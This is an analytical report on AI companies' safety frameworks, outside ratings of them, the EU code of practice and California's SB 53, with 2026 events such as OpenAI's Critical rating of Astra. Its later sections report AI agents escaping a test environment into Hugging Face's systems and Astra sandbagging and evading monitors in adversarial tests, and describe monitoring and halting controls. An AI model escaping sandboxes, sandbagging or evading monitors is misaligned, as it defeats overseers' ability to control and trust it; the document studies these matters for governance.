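METR's *Common Elements* is a checklist whose successive editions show which parts of the early frameworks other companies copied. In August 2024, METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and listed nine elements they shared. For the March 2025 edition, METR checked twelve frameworks for the same nine elements, and it repeated the exercise in December.

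| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | 12 | |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 | |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and NVIDIA added |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | |
| Timing of tests | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
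| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | 7 | |

The nine companies that joined the original three all adopted a rule for changing their frameworks. In March, only four of the nine had conditions for halting development, and only four said they would try to draw out everything a model could do. The elements that spread least were among those that could burden a company most, either by stopping its work or by revealing a danger it would then have to deal with.

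The totals rose slightly, from 84 of a possible 108 entries to 89. Some of the increase may come from how METR read the frameworks rather than from new promises. For example, METR's December list of dangers includes cyber operations for Anthropic, which its March list did not. Yet Anthropic had only reworded a footnote on security between those versions and still had no threshold for cyberattacks.

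Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine elements in both editions. They were unlikely to lose any, because METR built the list from what their frameworks had in common and counts an element as present however weak it is. OpenAI replaced its whole framework between the two editions and dropped its rule to test after every doubling of effective compute, but METR still credited it with the element on the timing of tests. The checklist is therefore useful for tracking how this kind of framework spread, but nearly useless for judging the revisions of the three companies that invented it. The same problem affects accountability, which METR found in all twelve frameworks by December, although the median governance score on SaferAI's scale was 20 percent.

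METR's list of dangers shows more of the changes. In March it included persuasion for OpenAI and NVIDIA. By December OpenAI had dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. The list named autonomous replication for OpenAI and the start-up Magic in March, but only for Magic in December.

### Three editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies from A to F in six areas, including safety frameworks. Each reviewer reads a file of evidence, decides how much each point should count, and gives one grade per area. The institute then averages the reviewers' grades. The table lists the framework grades from the July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the institute's *AI Safety Index*.

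| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D+ | D |

Google DeepMind gained a full letter grade when version 3.0 of its framework replaced version 2.0, but its SaferAI score did not change. Part of that gain probably did not come from the new text, because Anthropic and OpenAI each rose by a third of a grade between July and December 2025 without publishing a new framework. The panel had grown from six members to eight, and not every member grades every area, so the second edition's reviewers may have been more generous. If so, version 3.0 itself accounts for about two thirds of a grade. It would be reasonable for reviewers who value broad coverage to prefer it to version 2.0, and for SaferAI's graders to mark it down for vaguer wording.

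Anthropic's rise to a B- is harder to reconcile with the panel's comments. It followed version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse that change, and listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had weakened or voided such pledges. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in the web edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. The better grade presumably reflects other parts of the framework, since the institute praised its detail and its commitments to third-party audits.

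The index and SaferAI's ratings are not independent either. SaferAI analyzed the frameworks for the July 2025 edition. For the 2026 edition, the institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, but the panel did all the grading. Any agreement between them, such as placing Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the rest, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent assessments would be.

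### Marks for wording

xAI scored 75 percent on SaferAI's criterion for publishing information about risks. In July 2025 it had released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share its test results. It also scored 50 percent for the tone set by its leadership, partly because it wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security", while Google DeepMind scored 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues mention the missing model card themselves and accept that their method may overrate companies that write detailed promises and don't keep them. It may equally underrate companies that do more than they publish.

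Assessments that look beyond the frameworks can reverse a ranking. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's grading of frameworks, because it published specific scenarios for how its models could lead to a catastrophe. ailabwatch, which also counts research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. But for its own broad assessment, the Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how well they protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

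A company can also score well for detail when its underlying commitment is weak. One that sets a precise threshold far too high may outscore one that describes a sensible threshold loosely. OpenAI had the best score for listing known dangers, 63 percent, partly because it broke autonomy down into replication, sandbagging and other parts. Stelling and colleagues called these tracked subcategories, but OpenAI had put them in its Research Categories, so it received credit for naming a danger that it had just stopped measuring against a limit.

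Graders can also misread the older text, which distorts any comparison over time. When Anthropic announced version 2.0 of its framework, one critic wrote that the company had stopped specifying tests in advance. Another reader pointed out that version 1.0 had not required this. The critic withdrew the claim but still held that a pass mark of 50 percent had been a more objective trigger than the judgement that replaced it.

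Companies have mostly responded to the assessors by supplying information. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed the institute's survey for the 2026 edition. xAI did not, though it had in 2025. The nearest thing to a reply on substance is the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had made its own case for flexibility in 2024. If they are right, some of the vagueness that lowers companies' scores is deliberate and useful. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that loose wording may suit a document meant to help a company learn. It is much less suitable for a document that regulators are supposed to enforce.

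## What the EU code fixed in July 2025 and how companies rewrote their frameworks around it

The European Commission published the EU code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. A company that signs must have a safety framework and show it unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

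The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* set rules on most of the points that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had revised over the previous year.

| Matter | What companies had changed | What the code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | OpenAI stopped tracking it | Measurable tiers for harmful manipulation |
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic moved them to a list without thresholds | Measurable tiers for cyber offence |
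| Self-replication | All three removed the threshold that by itself required stronger safeguards | Attention to it as one source of loss of control, without a tier of its own |
| Unknown dangers | OpenAI ended its standing search | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Timing of tests | OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped fixed intervals | Trigger points that the company chooses and justifies |
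| Safety buffer | Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin | An "appropriate" safety margin |
| Insiders | Anthropic excluded staff with access to model weights | A security goal that covers insiders |
| Pauses | Google DeepMind wrote that its plans "may" include one | No further development, sale or use until the company finds the risk acceptable |

The code conflicts most clearly with company frameworks on insider threats. Anthropic had narrowed its security standard on insiders eight weeks before the code appeared, but the code counts senior managers, disgruntled employees and AI models with access to sensitive systems as possible insider threats. The code's rule on pauses is also firmer than anything in Google DeepMind's framework. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and many of the other rules depend on what is "appropriate", which the company judges first.

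### Manipulation back on the list

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, a company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

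OpenAI had dropped persuasion less than three months earlier, mainly because its Preparedness Framework counts only casualties and financial losses as severe harm. The code's definition of manipulation doesn't require either. It covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, and mentions damage to democratic processes. OpenAI signed the code, so it needed tiers for manipulation somewhere, even though its framework no longer had any.

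The better argument for dropping manipulation had been that it was hard to measure, and the code doesn't say how to measure it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, shows how uneven the available methods were. A model reaches the template's cyberattack tier when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. It reaches the AI research tier when it can do the same with machine learning projects of that length, or when it doubles researchers' speed. For manipulation, METR wrote only a bracketed note that a measurable tier should be defined. METR also left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its weapons tier, for reasons close to OpenAI's, although it warned that its example might not fully comply with the code.

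The list of compulsory risks shrank during drafting. The first draft, of November 2024, had six, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, of March 2025, the list was down to the present four. Around that time, some members of the European Parliament complained that testing for disinformation had become voluntary. In the final text, false content and risks to democratic processes are still only examples that a company must consider when it draws up the rest of its list, though a deliberate campaign to mislead a whole population would count as manipulation.

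### Outside evaluators, and two ways to do without them

Before a signatory releases a model, qualified independent evaluators must test it. They must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it. The code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. After the release, the company must give additional outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not retaliate against them for what they find, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

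This is much more than the companies had promised. OpenAI's version 2 provides for third-party tests only if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants them, and Google DeepMind's version 2.0 says the company "may" use external evaluators. When Google mentioned outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro without naming them, no rule required it to say more. A signatory must now explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office and pass on any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

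A company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the omission to the AI Office.

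The think tank interface had asked for nearly the same arrangement, with outside assessment by default and an exemption only after a four-week search for an evaluator had failed. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, has been more reserved, pointing out that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely and that outside assessment is not the only way to support a claim about safety. The exemption for failed searches meets the first concern, but it also tempts companies to search badly, for instance by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. The AI Office will therefore have to judge whether a company really tried.

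### When a new model resembles an old one

To use the exception for similar models, a company must compare its new model with a "safe reference model". For example, a company that wants to sell a cheaper model without outside testing for biological weapons risk first needs a reference model that either went through the code's full assessment or was on the market before the code was published. The company must know the reference model in detail and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must foresee no new way for it to cause harm.

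The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. For example, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report in April 2025, scored well below o3-mini on graduate-level science but above it at fixing software. Under the code, OpenAI might have been able to skip outside testing for biology, but probably not for cyberattacks, assuming coding tests count as relevant.

Companies' competitor clauses differ from the code's comparison, which requires a model whose risks are acceptable. OpenAI's clause, for example, applies when a rival has a dangerous model with poor safeguards. A rival's model will rarely qualify for the code's comparison, because the company would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's weights. The comparison's weak point is that any model on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference, even if nobody has assessed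 it to the code's standard.

The exception grew wider during drafting. METR's earlier template, written for the third draft, has a part on "safely derived models", which, judging by the name, were models made from one that a company had already assessed. The final version covers any sufficiently similar model, and a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called it "pretty broad ranging". The drafters also shortened the text, from 16 commitments on systemic risk in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to 10 in the final chapter.

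The code leaves open whether a company may consider its rivals' models when deciding that its own risk is acceptable. Signatories must gather information about the risks, and one suggested method is to study what other models on the market can do. No rule prevents a company from using this information to argue that its own model adds little risk, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could apparently sign without deleting their provisions on competitors. The code has one explicit exemption based on other models, which frees a company from the rules on securing a model if that model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

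### Reasons for the regulator, and perhaps for the public

A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. It must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of approving the update. At least every 12 months, it must also check whether the framework is still adequate and whether the signatory has followed it, and record any breaches and why they happened.

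These rules would have caught several omissions of the previous year. Anthropic took five and a half months to explain that it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4. OpenAI did not mention two deletions from its biology thresholds, and Google DeepMind gave no reason for abandoning its testing schedule. The code would still have allowed all of these changes, because companies tell the AI Office about an update only afterwards and don't need its approval. The main protection against loosening is a requirement that the framework remain "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. This requirement is hard to apply to any single clause.

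The public may see less under the code than companies promised at Seoul, where they agreed to explain changes to their frameworks publicly. The code requires them to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could comply by giving a detailed changelog only to the AI Office.

### Who signed

Twenty-six companies signed the code at first, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Six of the twelve companies that METR lists as having a framework appear as full signatories on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page also lists Mistral AI, although METR still could not find a published framework from the company in December 2025.

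xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said it supported AI safety, but it objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation and to the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused altogether. It said that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

A company that refuses to sign the code must still follow the AI Act, whose duties for these models, including assessing and reducing systemic risks, have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies. The Commission expects it to explain how, for instance by comparing its measures one by one with those in the code, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access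 to its models. Meta can therefore choose different methods, but it may have to explain each difference.

Signatories can also withdraw from the code at any time. The AI Office said it would consider companies to be acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every measure. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

### Google DeepMind's third framework

Google DeepMind was the first of the three leading companies to publish a new framework after the code, releasing version 3.0 ten weeks later, on 22 September 2025.

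| Matter | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | No CCL | An exploratory CCL, with SL2 security |
| Automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | A CCL | No separate CCL |
| High-impact cyberattacks | Costs fall at least tenfold, compared with using the AI tools of 2024 | Enough help to add severe harm, compared with having no generative AI |
| Faster AI research | "Substantially" faster, for example double | "Substantially" faster, with no example |
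| Safety case | Before general release | Before any external deployment and, for the AI research CCLs, large-scale internal use |
| Holding back development | The response plan "may" put it on hold | No such sentence |
| Approval | Names three councils | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Rivals' protocols | Adoption "may depend" on them | Condition removed |
| Changes to the framework | Periodic review | An update at least once a year, reviewed by governance bodies |

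The new CCL for manipulation covers a model that can systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations through its interactions with them. Google DeepMind recommends only modest security for such a model, because the harm would build up slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI had used similar considerations to help justify dropping persuasion altogether. Google DeepMind kept testing for manipulation and only reduced the safeguards, which seems a better use of the same argument. The definition contains no number, and it isn't obvious that it is "measurable" in the code's sense.

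The change to safety cases closes the gap that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro exposed. Google DeepMind can no longer avoid the review by calling a public release experimental, because the rule now covers external deployments in general. The rule also covers internal use of models that could do harm while helping to build their successors. OpenAI's version 2 requires only security controls in that case. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives both misuse and misalignment as reasons for the stricter treatment.

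Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covers misaligned agents more broadly than version 2.0 but promises less. Version 2.0, which dealt with models that deliberately undermine human control, called monitoring a model's reasoning an effective safeguard and said developers should test the monitor with control evaluations. Version 3.0 calls monitoring "one possible mitigation" and omits the passage on control evaluations. The company also describes its misalignment CCLs as "illustrative" and sets no criteria for acceptable risk for them. Under the code, loss of control is one of the four risks that need such criteria. Google DeepMind could answer that its AI research CCLs cover part of that risk.

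It also removed the general condition about rivals' protocols, but made it easier in one respect to rely on comparison with rivals, since the company may now judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's clause at least requires OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival.

Flynn and colleagues explained the additions but not the removal of a cyber CCL or of the sentence about pausing development. They described the CCL definitions as "sharpened", which is hard to reconcile with the removal of both numerical examples. The framework lists its earlier versions but not what changed between them, so readers of the public text have to find the deletions themselves. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller changelog.

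### Whether the code led or followed

There is little sign that companies adjusted their frameworks in anticipation of the code. Drafts were public from November 2024, but the companies' revisions over the next six months often moved away from them. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five weeks after a draft required companies to cover manipulation risk. Anthropic excluded insiders from the threats its framework covered, and Google DeepMind gave up its testing schedule. The companies may not have trusted the drafts to last. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that even its unchanged passages were not final.

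The code's form comes largely from the companies. Capability tiers with matching safeguards had been the core of Anthropic's policy since 2023. Signatories must write a report justifying each release, much like the Capability and Safeguards Reports that Anthropic introduced a month before the code's first draft. The drafters also cite the RAND study from which Google DeepMind took its security levels. However, on manipulation, outside evaluation and insiders, the code required measures that leading companies had never promised or had just given up.

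The code's influence on company frameworks is easier to see after July. The code calls for an early review when a company has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its framework's adequacy, or its own adherence, has been "materially undermined". Google DeepMind used both phrases in version 3.0 of its framework to say when it would update early. It also adopted terms such as "risk acceptance criteria" and "post-market monitoring". So much shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence, although Flynn and colleagues attributed the changes to lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice and did not mention the code.

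Version 3.1, of April 2026, fits the pattern even better. Google DeepMind raised its recommended security for the three misuse CCLs to a new level, "2+", meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, both of which the code requires signatories to plan for. The framework and the code also share background checks, inspection of training data for tampering, and isolated environments for running code as examples of security measures. The company replaced its illustrative CCLs for misalignment with a lower kind of threshold that does have criteria for acceptable risk. The newsletter review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the framework better overall but its new section on governance thin, with limited accountability to outsiders. The company also weakened one promise and now commits to reviewing the framework each year rather than updating it.

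xAI is a counterexample. It published its final framework three weeks after announcing that it would sign the safety chapter, with thresholds only for biological and chemical questions and for dishonesty. It had none for cyberattacks or manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) had predicted that the code would push developers towards safer practices, and the speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected significant effects only by mid-2026. For the published frameworks, the evidence so far is strong for Google DeepMind and weak for xAI.

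### Separate documents for the law

California added a second set of rules with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, report on each new model before releasing it, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

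In its analysis of the bill, the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Companies largely decide how strict their frameworks are. But the law forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) pointed out. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. That is a small sum for a leading AI company, though a public finding that it lied about safety could hurt it more.

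Anthropic responded by splitting its promises between two documents. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish a compliance plan for California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic also uses this plan, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for "other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, while Google DeepMind had instead put much of the EU code's language into its main framework.

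Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy then in force. The framework has tiers for weapons, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and cyber offence, and the voluntary policy had no threshold for cyber offence. Although Anthropic signed the EU code, its announcement does not list manipulation among the risks. The company may cover manipulation in a document that only the AI Office sees.

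The promises in the compliance framework are also firmer, because a company can be penalized for falsely claiming to have followed it. California's rule on misleading statements about compliance applies to the framework that the law requires, so it largely doesn't cover a company that makes its most ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a company can still abandon a safeguard if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Anthropic's argument that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows is therefore true only of the commitment to be transparent.

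Voluntary policies can be stricter than the legal requirements, and sometimes were. Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy barred Anthropic from training a more capable model if it could not secure one that needed ASL-3. SB 53 has no comparable rule. The EU code does, but lets the company decide what risk is acceptable. Two months after publishing its compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Companies may also promise too little in their compliance frameworks, because fewer promises leave them less to misstate. The EU's requirement to stay at the state of the art is therefore more important than its vague wording suggests, since the Californian law has no equivalent safeguard against a framework that is accurate and up to date but weak.

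## What became of the revised clauses when models reached the thresholds

Most of the clauses that companies revised in 2024 and 2025 concerned models they had not yet built, but by December 2026 they had built some of those models. OpenAI had treated several models as High and rated one Critical. Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met, less than nine months after rewriting the promises attached to it.

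### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI first reached High in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its models were approaching the threshold in June 2025, when it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, help from outside experts and more security controls. The first product it treated as High was ChatGPT agent, released that July, which could browse the web and run code by itself. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it applied the High safeguards as a precaution, including refusal training and classifiers to detect dangerous biology. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

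In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer, had the same rating. The rating did not prevent either release, since version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI release a High model once it judges the safeguards sufficient.

### How far OpenAI halted work on Astra

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of any model rated Critical until it had specified the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that rating, but it had not done so by August 2026, when it received test results for an upcoming model called Astra.

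OpenAI was already dealing with an accident from earlier that summer, when AI agents taking one of its hacking tests broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Astra had no part in the incident.

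On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. In the table, reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

| Date in 2026 | Astra's rating | What OpenAI stopped | What it continued or restarted |
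|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | None yet | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, including some for Astra | Smaller-scale training under stricter controls, after the two weeks |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that did |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | Its largest planned training run and many research tasks | Smaller training runs and tests |
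| 28 August | Possibly Critical | Some small experimental runs | The large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental runs | Preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Nothing further announced | General release, with limits on hacking help |

Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on when Astra became Critical. If that happened when OpenAI gave it the rating, the company probably complied, because the same announcement described the safeguards a Critical model needs. But a rating only records an ability that a model already has. Much of Astra's training was on hold in August, so the model probably had similar skills at the start and end of the month. If it was already Critical in early August, OpenAI should have stopped all development on 7 August until it had a standard. Instead it let work continue wherever the new security controls were in place, and it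 restarted its large run, meant for future versions of Astra, four days before it announced the rating.

OpenAI could reply that it had put new requirements in place before restarting, which amounts to specifying the safeguards. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI published no dated standard before 1 September. More importantly, version 2 does not clearly require a halt for a model that *may* be Critical. Anthropic's version 2.2 would have been clearer, because under it a model counted as dangerous once the company could not show otherwise.

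OpenAI's research still slowed down. The company wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. The framework accounts only for the later restrictions on Astra, such as the security controls of 7 August and a rule from the same day that monitors must watch every use of Astra with tools.

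An April 2025 edit to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also made it harder to argue for rating Astra High rather than Critical. OpenAI describes Astra as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That description fits the threshold in version 2 but falls short of the beta's "all software projects". Astra might still have qualified as Critical under the beta's alternative test, which concerned novel attacks.

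### What OpenAI accepted as enough

The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the answers were in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single web file.

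OpenAI then required safeguards to prevent malicious users from getting this kind of help, and to detect and contain harmful acts that the model might commit without such a user. It set no threshold for meeting either requirement. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that ailabwatch had criticised in 2025 as too loose.

In the published results, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at getting hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model, and OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch those, including classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considered risky. It also restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned a later programme for cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most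 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

To test for harmful acts by the model, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest hacking tasks from the original test and left surrounding security systems within reach as bait. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted those systems in 56 percent of trials and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and a model may behave well because it recognises the situation.

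OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. It also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage it had been told to attempt. OpenAI pointed out that these were adversarial tests and that, overall, Astra breaks security rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

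OpenAI's 2025 framework listed sandbagging of this kind only as a Research Category, so the finding did not trigger any required safeguard. Under Google DeepMind's version 2.0, also from 2025, the model would have moved up to the second level of instrumental reasoning if its monitor had failed such tests. OpenAI has no equivalent. It responded to the finding by extending its monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at considerable cost, and by calling for ways to check a model's alignment that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

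### A rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Axios described the framework as mostly dating from 2023. OpenAI seems not to have published a new version by early December, so version 2 apparently remains in force.

OpenAI now does more than its framework requires. Version 2 calls for testing during development only if forecasts justify it. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages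 staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity it covers.

In November OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the company trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

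These measures are more specific than anything in version 2, and they address risks from models still in training, which version 2 covered in little detail. But OpenAI announced them in blog posts, and until it adds them to the framework, it can drop them without amending that document.

It is also less clear who applies the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, separate senior staff are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI added that they all report to its head of safety (update in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

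### What Anthropic still promises to do alone

Anthropic revised its policy before its models reached the next thresholds. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, omits this sentence. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans for itself from those it recommends to the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The table is based on the July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

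| Danger | What Anthropic plans whatever others do | What it recommends to all developers |
|---|---|---|
| People with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain little help |
| Well-funded teams make new ones | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Defences that even well-resourced attackers cannot reliably beat, with security near RAND's SL4 |
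| Misaligned models sabotage important work | Report on abilities, monitoring and the level of risk | A strong argument that sabotage will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| AI automates research | Security research, full records of AI development, alignment tests and better red-teaming | Security near SL4, and controls on every insider, including the chief executive |

The last row is a recommendation that reverses version 2.2's exclusion of insiders. Anthropic now thinks that, at the research threshold, every developer should be able to withstand malicious staff with the highest level of access, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard itself.

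Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and filled part of the gap between its two weapons thresholds. The upper threshold had concerned state weapons programmes. Since version 3.3 (May 2026), it has applied if a model could spare any team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from having to recruit one of a few hundred specialists. But Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which version 2.2 had listed for investigation. Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave no explanation. The omission of cyber operations looks worse after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity and Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's separate compliance framework does cover cyberattacks.

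### When Anthropic would delay a model

Under version 2.2, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them only if a rival was careless. As Williams and Freund point out, it now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stronger ones only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors have them too.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Required safeguards apply | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
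| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Required safeguards apply | Delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| One competitor is careless | May lower safeguards, if it admits the risk and presses the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| A competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | No rule | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose three companies are about to automate AI research. Anthropic and one rival have strong safeguards ready, but the third does not. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to announce that it was using an exception before it relaxed anything. Under version 3.4, it would not need an exception, because neither of its promises to delay applies when Anthropic isn't the only leader and one of its competitors lacks strong safeguards.

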